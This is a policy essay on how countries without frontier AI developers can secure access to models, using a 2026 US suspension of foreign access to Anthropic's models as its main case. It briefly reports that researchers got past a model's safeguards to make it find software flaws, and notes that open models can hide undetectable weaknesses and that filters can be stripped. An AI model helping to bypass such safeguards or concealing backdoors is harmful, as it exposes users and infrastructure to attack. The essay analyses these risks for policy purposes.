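According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an order from the US government that Friday barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models. This included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

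The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests are right, America's allies lost access because of an ability that a Chinese model also had.

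The stronger model, Mythos 5, returned first, when the government approved it on 26 June for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the department had long held that using software remotely was not an export, but treated it as one in this order, a letter to a single company. The department cited, among other grounds, the risk from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the order also applied to Canadians and Germans. S&P Global (2026) reported that a senior Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and didn't have to.

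Within a week, more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts asked Washington to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order another step towards making such cut-offs normal. Semafor's *US Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* described European leaders as united in wanting their own frontier models.

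The order lasted 19 days, and Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so few customers can have suffered lasting harm. The order is strong evidence that a government can cut off access quickly, but weaker evidence that it would do so for long. Anthropic was losing sales and American users had lost the models too, so both the company and the government had reasons to settle quickly. A government that could exclude only foreigners would be under less pressure to settle.

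Companies can also withdraw access without being ordered to. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended its ban on Chinese customers to companies under Chinese control anywhere in the world, including any more than 50% Chinese-owned. A Singaporean firm could therefore lose access to Claude if a Chinese company bought 51% of its shares.

### Open models as insurance

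An open-weight model is the obvious protection against losing access, since anyone who has downloaded the parameters can keep using them. The best open models are Chinese, so Beijing's export policy matters even to countries that have never bought anything from a Chinese AI company.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites and apps, but covers the deployment of restricted models abroad. Beijing would therefore require permission only for the kind of access that it can't cut off later. Washington's order in June had restricted online use as well.

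The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, but access to future models is less certain. China could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters, a size that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max already exceed (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*).

Chinese developers have so far continued to release open models. The draft offers simplified licences for open-source exports, and within a week a Chinese state-affiliated account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai's new model, GLM-5.3, was available to download that same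 month. But this supply now depends on a government that discussed restricting foreign access to its most advanced models as recently as July.

If the releases stopped, existing copies would lose their value for defence fairly quickly. With capability doubling every six months, a copy that was seven months behind the frontier when the releases stopped would, a year later, be one-ninth as capable as the best model, unless its owner had improved it. It could still teach children and help doctors as well as before, but it might not find the weaknesses that a new American or Chinese model could exploit. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, describes the tendency of open models to catch up within months as the great equaliser "for now".

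Computing power limits what a country can do with its copy. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which fills the memory of 25 Nvidia H100 chips. At 2025 prices the chips cost a little under $800,000, so almost any government could afford to run one copy. If that copy could serve 1,000 people at once, a country with a million simultaneous users would need 25,000 chips, costing nearly $800 million.

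South Korea could pay that, but many poorer countries could not. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power. If everyone had the same model, the United States could run about three times as many copies as all other countries combined.

An open model's permanence makes it good insurance, but it also makes the model's faults hard to fix. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and could apply it to every user because they reached the model through Anthropic's own service. The developer of an open model can publish a similar filter, but a criminal can leave it out. A country that relies on downloaded models therefore shares them with anyone who might attack it. It also has to trust that the developer hasn't hidden a weakness in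 them, because inspecting the parameters might not reveal one.

### Countries without a frontier developer

A country such as Brazil, South Korea or Germany can try to secure its future by siding with the superpower it expects to win the AI race. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a study from December 2025, calls this strategy the *Vassal's Wager*. It succeeds only if the superpower wins, keeps control of its AI, avoids a ruinous war with its rival and then respects its ally's sovereignty.

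If the patron has a 60% chance of winning and an 80% chance of meeting each of the other conditions, the wager has about a 31% chance of succeeding. Even if a country knew which side would win, its chance of a good outcome would be only 51%. The numbers are invented, but this example shows why choosing the right patron is a small part of the problem.

Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could make their cooperation conditional, because they could delay a superpower's AI programme by withholding chips or the equipment for making them. But *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the superpowers could replace these suppliers within a few years. It also predicts that other countries will lose diplomatic influence as American or Chinese companies automate their economies.

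Forethought has published a more hopeful plan, meant mainly for democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. It argues that because the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China, they should demand the same commercial terms as American companies get, and comparable access for their armed forces. They could also host data centres for American AI companies and buy large stakes in those companies, so that cutting them off would do the United States more harm. If the United States still refused their demands, they could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China.

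The plan relies on the argument that an AI model creates value only in combination with factories, skilled workers, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies compete on price, German manufacturers and Korean shipyards may keep much of the gain. General-purpose technologies have often worked this way. The argument would be much less reassuring if AI and robots replaced the workers and factories instead of making them more productive, which is roughly the danger described in the 2025 study.

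Hosting a data centre doesn't guarantee access either. The June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so an American company would have had to obey it in Britain too. The British government could seize the building, but this would help only if the government could run the models inside.

The threat to turn to China also has to be believable. Doing so would be a huge reversal for countries that depend on American troops, and China might be no more reliable a supplier than the United States. The threat could still be useful if Washington thought there was even a small chance that an ally would carry it out.

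The United Arab Emirates bargained without any such threat. It gave up hopes of full technological independence and offered capital, energy and a useful location in return for American models and data centres. Chatham House describes it as dependent on the United States but "a valued partner, not a vassal state". That value gives the Emirates influence only as long as American companies need outside money and energy.

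Pooling resources would offer more independence. The *Blueprint* argues that European and other mid-sized economies could together train frontier models within a few years. Countries could share the high cost of training, and each could then run its own copy at home. But American companies were expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Chinese ones nearly $100 billion.

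The *Blueprint* also points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This number is less impressive than it looks, because it includes people born in France or India who have built their careers in California. A joint project would have to persuade many of them to move.

### Money, votes and ownership

Leaders could also agree in advance to share what they gain. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the best-known scheme, the *Windfall Clause*, in 2020. An AI company signs it before it becomes extremely rich, and promises to give away a rising share of any profits that are large compared with the world economy. One illustrative schedule is:

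| Part of yearly profit, as a share of world output | Share given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If world output were $100 trillion, a company with a yearly profit of $5 trillion would give away $809 billion. That is about $100 for each person in the world, which is a lot for the poorest families but little for most South Koreans. A court could enforce the promise against the company, but the company's government could override it, for example by banning payments to a rival country. The money also would not help a country whose power grid was under attack.

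Proposals for *international benefit sharing* would give countries a wider range of resources, including access to models, computing power and training for local engineers. Some offer these as a reward for accepting rules. Under O'Keefe's 2024 *Chips for Peace* plan, member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement.

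Part-ownership would give other countries a say in what the leader builds. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that the satellite organisation is a better model than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because AI will probably have mostly commercial uses. Intelsat's members invested in a shared network and voted in proportion to their shares. The United States began in 1964 with about 61%. Major decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's vote, so the Americans could block anything but needed some partners to pass a major decision. Permanent agreements in 1973 limited any member to 40% of the votes.

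Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* describes a small group of democracies building advanced AI together, with the United States holding 52% of the votes. Nobody could train frontier models outside the project. Under simple majority voting, the other members could never outvote the United States. If major decisions required a two-thirds majority, the United States would need support from partners with about 15% of the votes, and the other members could block a decision by voting together.

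Votes mean little if the largest member can leave with the computers, so the proposal spreads control over chips and model parameters among the members. This protects a junior partner better than a few extra votes would.

Intelsat is a poor precedent for including a rival. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own satellite network, Intersputnik, in 1971. The two networks could operate side by side because neither threatened the other. But a project that bans everyone else from training frontier models would look to China like an attempt to win the race.

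### What the nuclear bargain bought

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the largest attempt so far to trade restraint for access to technology. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear power and committed members to help one another develop it. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that each country settled the details of inspections later, in a separate arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

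In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them, and South Africa dismantled its own before joining the treaty in 1991. The bargain only partly explains this, because many countries that could have built a bomb also had American protection or didn't want to spend the money. But inspections made it easier for neighbours to believe one another's promises.

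The treaty worked less well for some of the countries that kept their side of it. The nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads more than half a century later. India never signed, and in 1974 it tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 2008, the main nuclear suppliers agreed to sell India civilian technology even though it had not given up its weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

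A similar bargain over AI would be harder to enforce, partly because civilian and military uses are difficult to separate. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3 to 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. There is no such test for a model that finds software flaws.

The AI customer would also be more vulnerable to its supplier than a country that buys reactor fuel. A power reactor typically runs for a year or more between fuel deliveries, which gives the country time to negotiate or find another seller, but Fable 5's users had no such period.

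### A package for South Korea

South Korea has no frontier developer, but it makes much of the world's advanced computer memory. Suppose it promises to keep supplying American companies and not to build frontier AI. In return, the United States makes six promises:

| American promise | Could the United States break it overnight? | What South Korea would still have |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the profits of frontier AI companies | Yes | Past payments |
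| The same online access as American companies and armed forces | Yes | Nothing |
| A copy of each new model within three months, with the keys | Only for future models | The latest copy it has received |
| 100,000 advanced chips in Korean data centres, plus replacements | Only for replacements | The chips, if nobody can disable them remotely |
| 5% of the votes in a joint AI project | Yes, if it controls the project's computers | Whatever the project has already delivered |
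| Military AI that refuses to attack South Korea | Perhaps, by retraining or replacing it | No protection once the new AI is in use |

Forethought suggests a promise like the last one, but admits that it would be binding only if the United States could not retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one without the restriction. A weaker version, in which the United States publishes how it trains its military AI, would be easier to accept and to reverse.

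If the United States broke the agreement, the online service would stop first. Suppose Korean companies and ministries ran their AI on 500,000 chips, 400,000 of them in American data centres. Korea would lose 80% of its AI computing power on the first evening. The remaining 100,000 chips could keep hospitals, the power grid and the armed forces running if the government had decided beforehand who would get priority. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and were not replaced, about 59% would still work after five years. By then, the model running on them would probably be badly out of date.

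South Korea could retaliate by stopping its memory chip exports. This would hurt the American AI industry, but more slowly, because companies could use their stocks while they looked for other suppliers. It would also cost South Korea one of its main sources of income. The threat might have little effect within a few years if the superpowers replace foreign suppliers as quickly as predicted in the 2025 study.

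A better contract would exchange small amounts at a time. Each month's shipment of memory would depend on that month's delivery of AI chips, and South Korea would not sign the next large supply contract until it had tested its copy of the latest model. If the United States stopped delivering, it would gain at most a month of free supplies. South Korea could also require that every essential service can run on Korean computers, and it could practise disconnecting from the American ones.

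The package still wouldn't defend South Korea by itself. The country relies on American troops and nuclear weapons, and a president willing to cut off its AI might withdraw those too. South Korea should therefore be especially reluctant to promise not to train frontier models. The June order showed that Washington can end online access in an afternoon, and rebuilding a research team could take years.
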